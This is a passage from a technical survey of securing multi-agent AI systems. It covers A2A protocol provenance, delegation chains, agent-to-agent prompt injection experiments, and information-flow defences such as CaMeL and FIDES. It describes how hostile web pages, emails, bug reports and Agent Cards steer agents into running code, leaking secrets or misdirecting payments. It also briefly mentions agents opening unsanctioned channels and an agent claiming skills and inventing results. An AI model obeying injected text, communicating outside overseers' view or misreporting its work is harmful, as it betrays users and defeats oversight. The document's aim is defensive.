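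The last field is simple to set for an agent with a narrow job. The reader, for example, never needs to give orders, so its harness can mark everything it sends as data. But the mark only restricts the planner if the planner's harness enforces it, because a mark in the prompt is just more text, which the model may not follow.

Proposed record formats don't yet cover all the information needed to trace a message between agents. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes a minimal record containing the sender, the recipient, the applicable policy, and hashes of the content and its context. It has no field for the user, the task, the sources or the kind of message. A longer version adds a sequence number and the hash of the previous event, which show the order of the log entries but not which message led to which. The paper presents a design but doesn't evaluate it.

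### How the Agent2Agent protocol identifies agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a common format that lets agents from different makers find each other and delegate tasks. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, and the first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes production use and support on the major cloud platforms.

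An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a file listing the agent's name, skills, network address and login requirements. Another agent, the client, reads the card and sends a message. The client usually gets back a task, which it can track until the results arrive.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* handles identity outside the messages. The client should check the server's certificate, as a browser does with a website. The client sends its own credentials with every request, and the server must authenticate each one. The executor's software can therefore identify the client that is calling. But *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) points out that A2A doesn't pass identity from one delegation to the next, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. The executor could identify the planner but not the employee.

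The A2A message format does little to show where a message originated. Every message has a role, but the role "user" means only that the client sent it to the server, so the planner's order arrives with the same role as the employee's original request. If the executor's harness copies that role into the prompt, the order reaches the model as though a person had typed it. The format also has a content type called "data", but this means structured data, such as a table, and doesn't mark the content as information rather than instructions.

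A2A comes closest to separating data from requests in its rule that agents should return results as "artifacts" and use messages to communicate about the task. The reader's summary would arrive as an artifact, which the planner's harness could treat as data. But once the planner turns the summary into an order, the distinction is lost, because the order is a message.

The specification has no dedicated field for sources either, though developers can add one as an extension. Its example is a citation extension that gives each source's title, authors, web address, access date and relevant passage. The sending agent supplies the citations, so the receiver could not tell from them whether any were false or missing.

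Lotfi and colleagues also object that A2A's contexts, which group related tasks and messages, have no owner, so any authenticated client with a valid identifier could read or corrupt another client's context. The objection seems too strong for version 1.0, which requires servers to check authorisation on every request and restrict results to what the caller may see. However, each developer must define those limits, and a careless definition would again expose contexts to other clients.

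### Reconstructing the delegation chain

In A2A, the agent that receives a request creates the task's identifier, which makes a chain of requests awkward to rebuild. The employee's request might become task 1 at the planner, which then sends requests that become task 2 at the reader and task 3 at the executor. The executor's log lists task 3 with the planner as caller. To trace task 3 back to the employee, an auditor needs a record at the planner that connects it to task 1. The specification recommends but doesn't require that messages list related tasks.

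The protocol's own history isn't a reliable substitute for such a record, because each agent decides which messages to keep and may discard progress reports and anything sent before the task began. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) says that companies instrument the connections between agents separately from the connections to tools, and advises developers to put the task and context identifiers on their trace spans from the start. The planner should also log each pair of identifiers as it delegates.

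Alternatively, the message can carry the chain. One way to build this is for each sender to sign a link that refers to the link before it:

c_k = Sign_k(sender, recipient, task, H(m_k), H(c_(k-1)))

Here m_k is the k-th message, H is a hash function, and Sign_k means that the k-th sender signs everything in the brackets. The executor checks that every signature is valid, that each link's recipient is the next link's sender, and that the task stays the same. Because each link names its recipient, an outsider who copies the chain can't present it as a delegation to themselves.

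Such a chain would prove that the employee gave the planner a task and that the planner gave the executor this order under that task, but not that the order served the task. A manipulated planner can attach a genuine chain to a harmful order, as happens in the example. The chain helps an auditor find the texts of the task and the order, but someone still has to compare them. Lotfi and colleagues note that an existing standard for permission tokens supports signed delegation chains, but agent protocols leave its use optional, so an agent can't count on receiving a signed chain.

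Requests for approval travel along the same chain in the other direction. An A2A agent that needs permission can pause its task and ask its client. If the client is also an agent, it can do the same, and so on until the request reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), which promotes the project's own identity system, points out that A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The protocol also doesn't require the agents along the way to forward the explanation word for word. The employee might approve "send the meeting documents" when the executor had asked about emailing a contract to an unknown address. An auditor would need the wording at each step to notice the discrepancy.

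### What a valid signature leaves unproved

Version 1.0 specifies how to sign an Agent Card. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and signs the result. The client converts the card in the same way, obtains the publisher's public key and checks the signature. Signing is optional, and clients are advised but not required to verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers must turn on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

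A valid signature doesn't show that the signer's key belongs to Acme. The signed part of the card may include the key's web address, so an attacker can write a card in Acme's name, sign it with a new key and point to a copy of that key on the attacker's own site, and the check would succeed. To prevent this, the client has to know in advance which keys or addresses belong to Acme. As Ghumare explains, a signature protects the card's integrity, and the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This account is more accurate than the Linux Foundation's, which advertises signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification".

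Even a card signed with the right key is only the publisher's description of its own agent. Lotfi and colleagues observe that A2A has no way to test the skills listed on a card, so an agent can claim a skill it lacks, receive sensitive work and return invented results. The card's text may also enter the client's prompt. Ghumare cites an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which hostile instructions reach the client agent this way. A signature would not prevent this if the publisher wrote the instructions, because it protects the card only from later changes.

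The signature covers only the card. A2A messages and results have no signature field, and encryption protects them only in transit, so no one can later prove from a stored message who sent it. A developer could add signatures to the messages, which would help in a dispute between two companies. In the example, though, the reader and the planner would both have signed their messages correctly, and the contract would still have gone to the attacker.

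### Experiments on attacks that pass between agents

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) demonstrated this weakness before A2A had a stable version. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, they gave systems built with open-source frameworks tasks that involved web pages and files written by an attacker. With GPT-4o and web content, the systems ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator, the component that decides which agent acts next. Some other combinations of model and orchestrator ran it in every trial.

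The attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused to carry out harmful actions, so a developer can't establish that a system is safe by testing its agents one at a time. The wide range of results with a single model also suggests that the software routing the messages has a large effect, as it did with memory poisoning in OpenClaw and Hermes.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful request from one source will accept it from another agent. They published two sets of results, which differ a lot:

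| Source of the harmful request | Models that complied, first version (of 17) | Models that complied, revised version (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | 7 | 17 |
| Retrieved document | 9 | 15 |
| Another agent | 14 | 18 |

The revised version is much weaker evidence that models trust other agents more than users, although people often cite the first version for that claim. The counts for agents and users now differ by only one model, but the revision still shows that a request from another agent is at least as dangerous as one from a user. The number of models that gave in to direct instructions rose from 7 to 17, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the attacks. The counts record whether a model gave in, not how often, so they can't be compared with the percentages from Triedman and colleagues.

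Some attacks also copy themselves. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that a hostile instruction can make each agent repeat it to the next. Lotfi and colleagues note that this works even when the agents don't share all their communication. Lee and Tiwari's defence was to tag each message as coming from an agent, a very basic form of provenance. Tagging reduced the spread considerably when combined with other safeguards.

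The 2024 and 2025 results come from models that companies have since replaced, so the rates probably don't describe current systems. In 2026 memory tests by Gao and colleagues, false entries from other agents did more damage than entries from users. This is consistent with the earlier results, though the tests measured wrong answers rather than harmful actions. Lotfi and colleagues still list the spread of a compromise from one agent to another as an open problem and offer no measurements of their own.

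### Channels that nobody declared

All of this assumes that agents communicate by sending messages, but they can also communicate through anything that one agent can write to and another can read. If the reader saves its summary in a shared folder and the executor opens it the next day, no A2A message passes between them. The executor's trace shows that it read a file, but not that the file contained another agent's summary of a stranger's web page. Calendar entries, support tickets and even file names can carry information between agents in the same way.

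Agents can start using such channels without an attacker, as they did with the unsanctioned message board in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion. Brömme's design would not have recorded messages sent that way unless somebody had thought to capture them.

A deployer can start by listing every place two agents share and removing write access where the work doesn't need it. Where write access remains, the storage service can record who wrote each item and attach the same source labels a message would carry. Recording in the operating system's kernel, as Agent-Warden does, can also reveal links through files that nobody listed, though only on the machines it covers. The deployer can't be certain the list is complete, because two agents with access to the public internet can communicate through a site the deployer has never heard of.

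### Messages in a form people can't read

In some experimental systems, agents exchange internal model data instead of text. A language model represents each token as long lists of numbers, and it keeps some of them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. One agent can pass this cache to another, which then continues as if it had processed those tokens itself.

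Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS in which only the last agent produces text. On nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and programming, it was up to 14.6% more accurate than single models and agents that exchange text. It also produced 71% to 84% fewer tokens than the text-based systems and ran about four times as fast. These are benchmark results, but savings of this size give developers a reason to use such methods.

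If the three agents in the Acme example worked this way, the log would contain only numbers, with no summary or written order. The harness could still record the sender, the task and the place in the chain, and could hash and sign the numbers like any other file. But nobody could read the numbers to find out whether the planner had passed on a fact or a command, or whether they included the attacker's address.

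Storing the numbers would also be expensive. The size of the cache for each token is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the heads are the parts of each layer that store values for later use, and the 2 is there because each head stores two lists. For a model with 36 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 147,456 bytes. A message of 1,000 tokens would take up about 147 megabytes, compared with roughly 4 kilobytes as text.

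An auditor who had the stored numbers and the same model could ask the model to put the numbers into words. This might help an investigation, but the model could leave something out, and the auditor would have no original text to check against. Having a second writer record the numbers wouldn't solve this, since it would hold an accurate copy of the same unreadable data.

The method requires models with compatible internals, so for now it mainly suits agents that one company runs on its own machines. The company can still require text wherever a message crosses a trust boundary. In the example, the reader would have to write down its findings before the planner received them. This is somewhat slower, but it lets the harness label the findings and the auditor read them.

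## Keeping untrusted data from directing actions

A label on a message or memory entry has no effect unless code refuses an action because of it. Information-flow control is the established method for writing such code. Wang and colleagues trace it to Denning's 1976 work on ordinary programs and list several recent systems that apply it to agents. The harness records where each piece of data came from, keeps that record through every processing step, and checks it before the agent does anything with consequences, so the method doesn't depend on anyone recognising hostile text.

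### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an outsider could have written or altered the data. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read it. When an agent derives a new piece of data y from x_1 to x_n, the new label is the most restrictive combination of the old ones:

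label(y) = label(x_1) ⊔ label(x_2) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(x_n)

For integrity, the symbol ⊔ (called "join") means that y is untrusted if any input is untrusted. For confidentiality, it means that only people who may read every input may read y. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one report, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

Costa and colleagues label a model's output with the combined labels of everything in its context, whereas MemLineage can ignore influences it estimates to be weak.

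Before a consequential tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

- Integrity: the choice of tool and all its arguments must be trusted.
- Confidentiality: everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

The confidentiality policy alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage because a manipulated agent can send data only to people already allowed to see it. With the integrity policy alone, the agent can still disclose private data, but only when trusted input leads it to. A deployer can also set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted message text.

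### One request, label by label

Suppose Alice tells her agent to "send Bob the file he asked for in his last email". Bob's email asks for the budget, which Alice, Bob and Carol may read. The deployer requires the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted. The attachment may be untrusted, but the recipient must be allowed to read it.

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone |
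| Bob's address, from Alice's contacts | Trusted | Alice, Bob |
| The text of Bob's last email | Untrusted | Alice, Bob |
| The file name that a model finds in the email | Untrusted | Alice, Bob |
| The budget as stored on Alice's drive | Trusted | Alice, Bob, Carol |
| The budget as fetched under that file name | Untrusted | Alice, Bob |
| The call that emails it | Trusted tool and recipient, untrusted attachment | Bob is permitted, so the call runs |

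The agent's copy of the budget becomes untrusted because text from outside determined which file the agent fetched, even though fetching it didn't change its contents. Carol is also no longer allowed to read the copy, so if Alice then asked the agent to forward it to Carol, the harness would refuse, although Carol can open the original.

Suppose an attacker has taken over Bob's account. If they ask in the email for the salary list, which only Alice may read, the check fails because Bob isn't a permitted reader. If they give a different delivery address, the check fails because the recipient is untrusted. But if they name another file that Bob may read, the check passes and the agent sends the wrong file, because the labels show where the file name came from but not whether it is correct.

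The rule can also block an honest request. People often ask for a file because they can't open it, and Bob wouldn't then be among its permitted readers. Someone with authority over the file would have to declassify it, which means deliberately permitting a flow that the labels forbid. Alice's request doesn't clearly give that permission, since she may not remember which file Bob wanted.

The table also holds only if the decision to email Bob is still trusted after the agent has read his message. If one model had read both the request and Bob's message, its whole context would be untrusted, and so would every call it proposed. The main designs differ in how they keep the decision separate from that message.

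### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models and an ordinary software controller. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller passes work between them and stores all untrusted text in variables.

For Alice's request, the privileged model requests Bob's last email, and the controller stores the text as VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name. It calls the quarantined model to extract the file name from VAR1, and the controller stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to fetch the file named in VAR2 and send it to Bob, without processing any of Bob's text itself.

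An instruction in the email therefore can't add or replace a tool call. This holds as long as the user's input is trustworthy and no bug in the controller lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed list of categories and the controller checks that the answer is on the list.

The user still reads the quarantined model's output, so an attacker could use an email to try to persuade the user to copy private data to a website. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes an assistant less pleasant to use.

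Its larger weakness is that hostile text can still change the values that the tools receive. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, April 2025) describes an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in meeting notes. An attacker who can write to the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model still makes the calls it planned, but the document goes to the attacker.

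Private data can also leak into text the agent was going to send anyway. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that answers an email while it has access to private notes. Without labels, an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which the agent then sends. If the software labels the notes as private and applies the same label to any answer derived from them, it can block the reply.

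Some later systems separate the models but relax Willison's rule. *ORBIT* (2026) tests a dual-model defence in which the quarantined model summarises untrusted content and the privileged model reads the summary. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), which protects agents built into web browsers, similarly uses a quarantined agent to clean the text that tools return before the privileged agent reads it. These systems can adapt more easily to what they find, but instructions in the untrusted content can remain in a summary. Because the systems depend on a model to remove those instructions, their results provide little evidence about Willison's original design.

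### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Its privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For Alice's request, the program might look like this:

```
email = last_email_from("Bob")
name  = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does he ask for?", email)
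file  = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=contacts("Bob"), attachment=file)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program line by line and tracks which variables each variable came from. Each value has tags, called capabilities, that record its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the tool's policy. Here the recipient comes from Alice's contacts, so the interpreter can send the email without her approval. In the version with the meeting notes, the address comes from an untrusted file, so the interpreter can stop and prompt her to approve it.

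CaMeL therefore keeps the dual-model pattern's guarantee about actions and adds one about data. Untrusted text can't change the program, and a value derived from it can't be passed as an argument that the policy reserves for trusted data. Both guarantees assume that the interpreter is correct and that the user's request is trustworthy. The guarantee about data also depends on policies that someone has to write and maintain.

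Willison points out that the design also improves privacy. The company that hosts the privileged model never sees the emails or files, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

Writing the program before reading untrusted text is a problem when the program's steps depend on that text. If Alice asks her agent to do whatever Bob's email asks, no program written before reading the email can list the right tool calls. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that a system can plan again during the task or pass restricted feedback to the privileged model. Both remedies give untrusted text some influence over the plan.

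The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they often need to see one screen before choosing the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the dual-model pattern to such agents without adding CaMeL's data policies. It restricts how the privileged model can call the quarantined one and adds redundant checks, but false data on the screen remains a risk.

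Information can also escape through code that the interpreter doesn't track. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies such a leak in CaMeL, whose interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed programs. The loop has no labels, so if private data determines whether a program fails, the retry can reveal something about that data.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text behind variables

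Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES for agents that choose one tool call at a time. The harness keeps a running label for the context. When a tool returns a result, the harness stores any field that would make this label more restrictive in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. With Bob's email, the harness might show the model the authenticated sender and the date but hide the subject and body.

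The model can use a variable as an argument, and the harness inserts the contents along with their label just before the policy check. The decision to send an untrusted file can therefore still be trusted. If the model needs to know what a variable contains, it can ask a quarantined model, whose answer goes into another variable. It can also open the variable, but this adds the text to the context and restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

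Without variables, an agent that reads one stranger's email has its whole context labeled untrusted from then on, and a strict policy blocks every consequential tool call. FIDES delays this by keeping the email in a variable, outside the context, for as long as possible.

FIDES can also limit how much information the planning model receives from a variable. For example, a user might ask the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, so the planning model receives a single bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. The harness records the type of answer in the label, and a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

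This allows some tasks whose steps depend on untrusted data, but the answer may be false, and a false "yes" is enough to create an unwanted event. Several answers together can also carry more than one bit, and twenty can distinguish about a million possibilities. The join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, so the combination rule doesn't count how many answers the model has read, and a careful deployer would limit the number separately.

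The security guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, user messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the policies cover the actions that matter. It doesn't cover the quality of the result. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary, which the agent then sends as planned. A deployer could prevent this by requiring the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of outside emails. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES also doesn't keep its labels when the agent writes a new memory entry.

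### Leaks through the agent's decisions

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy. Under this property, if an agent makes the same sequence of calls on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secret parts, everything public must end up the same. The definition does not cover how secrets affect which calls the agent chooses to make.

An outsider who can see some of those calls may therefore learn confidential information from the agent's decisions. If an agent checks a supplier's website every day and stops after reading a confidential contract, the supplier may guess why. A stricter property, non-interference, would prevent this. According to Costa and colleagues, enforcing it would in practice mean forbidding calls with public effects once the agent has read anything secret. They accept the smaller leak to keep agents usable, and the design of web browsers involves a similar compromise.

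An agent can also leak data through a routine action. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses EchoLeak, an attack in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot include an image in its reply. The image's web address contained the user's data, so loading the image sent the data to the attacker. The assistant could also load images in normal replies, so the request itself was not unusual. The proposed fix withdraws permission to load images as soon as the agent reads untrusted text.

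The basic version of FIDES checks tool calls but treats replies to the user as harmless. The design lets deployers extend the check to replies, which they would have to do if their chat window loads images.

### What the AgentDojo results show

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, in a passage that Willison quotes. That phrase doesn't show how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete. The FIDES experiments are more informative about how a defence affects task completion, because they compare the same model with and without each part of the defence.

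Costa and colleagues used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. They paired every task with every attack goal in its setting, using an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. The results below are for GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The attack counts include only successes the researchers confirmed by hand, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

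| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the remaining attacks in both agents, so FIDES's variables matter mostly for usefulness, where they recovered about eight percentage points on average compared with an ordinary agent under the same checks. Travel was an exception because its policies allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context, so the ordinary agent could use them.

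The result of zero successful attacks depends on two choices the researchers made. They labelled as untrusted every kind of field that any AgentDojo attack used, whereas a real deployer has to choose the labels without knowing where an attack will come from. They also excluded attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks still succeeded against FIDES. The exclusion is reasonable for a test of the policies, but it means the result doesn't cover the false data that these designs don't claim to stop.

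Costa and colleagues call the loss of usefulness modest, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 84% to 50%. The gap was somewhat smaller during an attack, when the ordinary agent without checks completed 72% of tasks on average and FIDES with checks still completed 50%.

Part of the loss comes from the design and part from the model. The researchers classified each task by whether its steps depend on data the agent has yet to read. Tasks without this dependence, all of which FIDES should ideally complete, make up 95% of the workspace tasks, 90% of travel, 56% of banking and 57% of Slack. In banking, FIDES was already close to that ceiling. Many of the tasks it failed there ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, and the policy is meant to block them. In the workspace and travel settings, FIDES was far below the ceiling because GPT-4o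 often confused variable names or didn't use the quarantined model when it should have. (The comparison is rough, since AgentDojo also gives credit for some tasks that an agent completes by guessing.)

A better model can reduce only the second kind of loss, because it wouldn't make it safe to follow payment instructions in a stranger's file. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over an ordinary agent with policy checks grew to 16 percentage points. Companies have since released much stronger models, so failures caused by confused variables are probably less common now.

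The tested version of FIDES also lacked the yes-or-no answers, because Costa and colleagues found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The results therefore don't show how many more tasks involving untrusted data FIDES could complete with them.

Avoiding untrusted data can lead an agent to miss relevant evidence. In one case, an agent was asked to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. It looked at the amounts, decided that a large one was suspicious and changed the password. This completed the task, and the policy allowed it because the agent had never opened the untrusted subject lines, which a careful person would have read.

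### Later systems that rely partly on a model

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that uses information-flow control to protect an agent that holds someone's private records while other people ask it for help. The adversary is one of those people and makes only ordinary requests, such as an invitation to contribute to a shared page. The study does not cover prompt injection.

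FlowSeal labels each sensitive record with its owner and tracks which records the agent has read. Code outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to approved recipients and blocks calls to forbidden ones. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed message and decides whether the message reveals any of them.

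The researchers tried three new attacks against a defence that relied on detailed instructions in the agent's prompt. Between 44% and 76% of the sensitive items leaked, depending on the attack. With FlowSeal, 0.5% to 2.3% leaked. In a small live test with Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was 35% with another defence and zero with FlowSeal. That test counted only facts that appeared word for word, so it did not measure leaks through paraphrase, which the researchers name as the checking model's main weakness.

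FlowSeal's proof of confidentiality holds except when the checking model makes a mistake. When the researchers replaced that model with a rule that approved everything, 25% of the items leaked in one of the attacks, and with a rule that blocked everything, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. This part of FlowSeal is a guardrail, because the code guarantees that the check takes place but the result still depends on a model.

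FlowSeal completed 72% of ordinary tasks, close to the best alternative's 76%, but those tasks required no private information. In another test, the records' owner would consent to a disclosure whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal completed only 33% of these disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mostly because the agent asked less often. Some of its low leak rate may therefore come from the agent sharing less in general.

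The paper also claims, mistakenly, that FIDES leaves policy enforcement to the language model. FIDES checks its policies in code before each tool call. Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, so their results don't show which of the two systems protects private records better.

*SafeFlow* (2026) extends label tracking to groups of agents. It combines their messages and tool calls into one graph and looks for paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. In the meeting example, such a graph could connect the attacker's web page to the executor's email. It applies fixed rules to the finished graph, but language models supply some of the annotations used to build it, so the verdict on the same attack may vary between runs.

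### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, now includes FIDES. The feature is optional and still marked experimental, and the announcement gives no figures on its use. Microsoft has also described prototypes for its coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI and for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools.

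The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports in a public software project. A stranger's report contains an instruction to read a password file and post it as a comment. The software labels the report as untrusted and the password file as private. Even if the model follows the instruction and reads the file, the harness blocks the comment, because the context now contains private data and anyone can read the comments. A separate rule prevents the agent from changing files while untrusted text is in its context. The software also logs the labels and the policy decision for each call, so an auditor can see the decisions, which a standard trace lacks.

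By default, the software treats a tool's output as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label it. A single unlabelled web search could remove the protection without causing an error. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled everything.

Labels also spread quickly in this version. By default, the software hides untrusted results behind variables, but a developer can turn this off to make the agent easier to debug. With hiding off, one untrusted report restricts the rest of the run unless someone removes the report from the context.

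### When users approve every exception

A developer can have the software ask the user to approve each call it would otherwise block. This makes the agent more useful, but the protection then depends on the user's attention. In 2023, Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Debenedetti and colleagues also list user fatigue among CaMeL's limitations. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged, as Willison recounts.

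Information-flow control can reduce the number of approval requests, because the user sees one only when a call breaks a policy, not before every email. But if the labels are too broad, most requests will concern harmless calls, and users will get used to approving them. Microsoft acknowledges that its approval requests are coarse. They show the tool and the label that caused the block, but not how the labels combined.

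If the agent asks Alice every week whether it can send Bob the same harmless report, she could give him permanent access to the report. The agent would then no longer need to ask about it, and she would be more likely to notice when the agent asked about the salary list.

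## Limiting an agent's authority outside the model

Labels restrict which data may influence an action, but an agent with its user's credentials can otherwise do anything the user can. If the payments agent logs in to the bank as its user, one bad tool call can pay from any account the user can. Programs acted with other people's authority long before language models existed, and a few ideas from the 1970s and 1980s cover most of what a designer needs to handle.

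### What older ideas imply for an agent with a user's credentials

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, which checks programs' attempts to use files, devices and other programs. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, check every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

An instruction in the agent's prompt meets none of these conditions. Hostile text can override it, the model may not apply it to every call, and nobody can test a language model on every input. A policy engine in the harness can be small, but it may not be tamper-proof. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that even leading products run the policy engine in the same process as the agent. They quote Microsoft's description of its Agent Governance Toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level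 isolation". An attacker who gets code running in that process could alter the rules.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, require a system to check every access to every object for authority, a condition known as complete mediation. Agents can easily break this rule. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected two harnesses to an outside gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to perform the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request.

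Least privilege, from the same 1975 paper, means that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires. Paying Acme's invoice requires permission for one payment, but the user's login also covers other payees, larger amounts and perhaps changes to the account itself.

The confused deputy, which David C uses to explain prompt injection, comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler with permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing file. A user without access to the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The operating system had correctly checked the compiler's permission, but it had not checked the permission of the user who chose the file.

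An agent with its user's credentials has the same fault. The bank accepts the valid login, even though the account number came from a stranger's invoice. Least privilege alone doesn't solve this, because an agent that can only pay invoices can still pay the wrong account. Hardy's remedy was to tie permission to each file, so that whoever names a file must also supply the permission to write to it. The payments agent would need a permission that names the payee and the amount, which an invoice's text can't supply.

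### One payment through a policy enforcement point

Suppose an employee in the accounts team asks the agent to pay Acme 900 euros, and the model proposes the payment. Before anything reaches the bank, the harness sends these inputs to the policy enforcement point:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The payments agent | A credential that the harness holds |
| User | An employee in accounts | The user's login |
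| Tool | make_payment | The model |
| Arguments | 900 euros, Acme's account number | The model |
| Data class | The amount comes from the user, the account number from the supplier spreadsheet | The harness's labels |
| Current permission | None for this particular payment | The authorization server |

The model supplies only the tool and its arguments, so an attacker who has manipulated it can't invent the user's name or the data class. A short policy for this agent might look like this:

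```
read_suppliers
  1  allow  if the user works in accounts
make_payment
  2  deny   if the user does not work in accounts
  3  deny   if the account number comes from an untrusted source
  4  deny   if the account is not in the supplier spreadsheet
  5  allow  if the amount is at most 1,000 euros
  6  allow  if a valid permission covers this exact payment
  7  ask    otherwise
any call that no rule covers
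  8  deny
```

The first matching rule applies. Rule 5 allows the payment of 900 euros, while a payment of 9,000 euros reaches rule 7, which requires approval. Rules 3 and 4 overlap, but neither replaces the other. If a hostile invoice gave the account number of Initech, another supplier in the spreadsheet, rule 3 would stop the payment but rule 4 would not.

The enforcement point then writes a record with the time, the task, the six inputs, the policy version, the verdict and the rule that produced it. It should write this record before it releases the call, so that no payment goes through unrecorded. If the harness can't reach the enforcement point, it has to treat the call as denied.

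Kodathala's gateway also returns the reason for each denial to the agent, for example that the user's role doesn't permit the tool. This helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but it shows a manipulated agent where the limits are, so several denials within one task are worth a person's attention.

### A check on another machine

aiAuthZ runs this check on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Even an attacker who controls the agent's machine can't read or rewrite the rules.

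The gateway also verifies who sent each message. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway, and for every message the user's software computes a code from the key, the user and session identifiers, a hash of the message, the time and a random number. The gateway recomputes the code and rejects the message if the codes differ, if the time is off by more than 300 seconds, or if the random number has appeared before. Each tool call must carry the identifier of the latest verified message in its session, so an email claiming that the owner has approved something gives the agent no extra authority. The identifier expires after a while, so an agent that works overnight would need another source of authority.

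Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on incidents from a two-week live trial of agents. Each attack was run five times against each model, and a model got credit for a refusal only if it never made the dangerous call. The 14 models that completed all eight attacks refused between 38% and 100% of them. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made. This result was almost guaranteed, because the policy reserved those tools for the owner and the test treated the caller as someone else.

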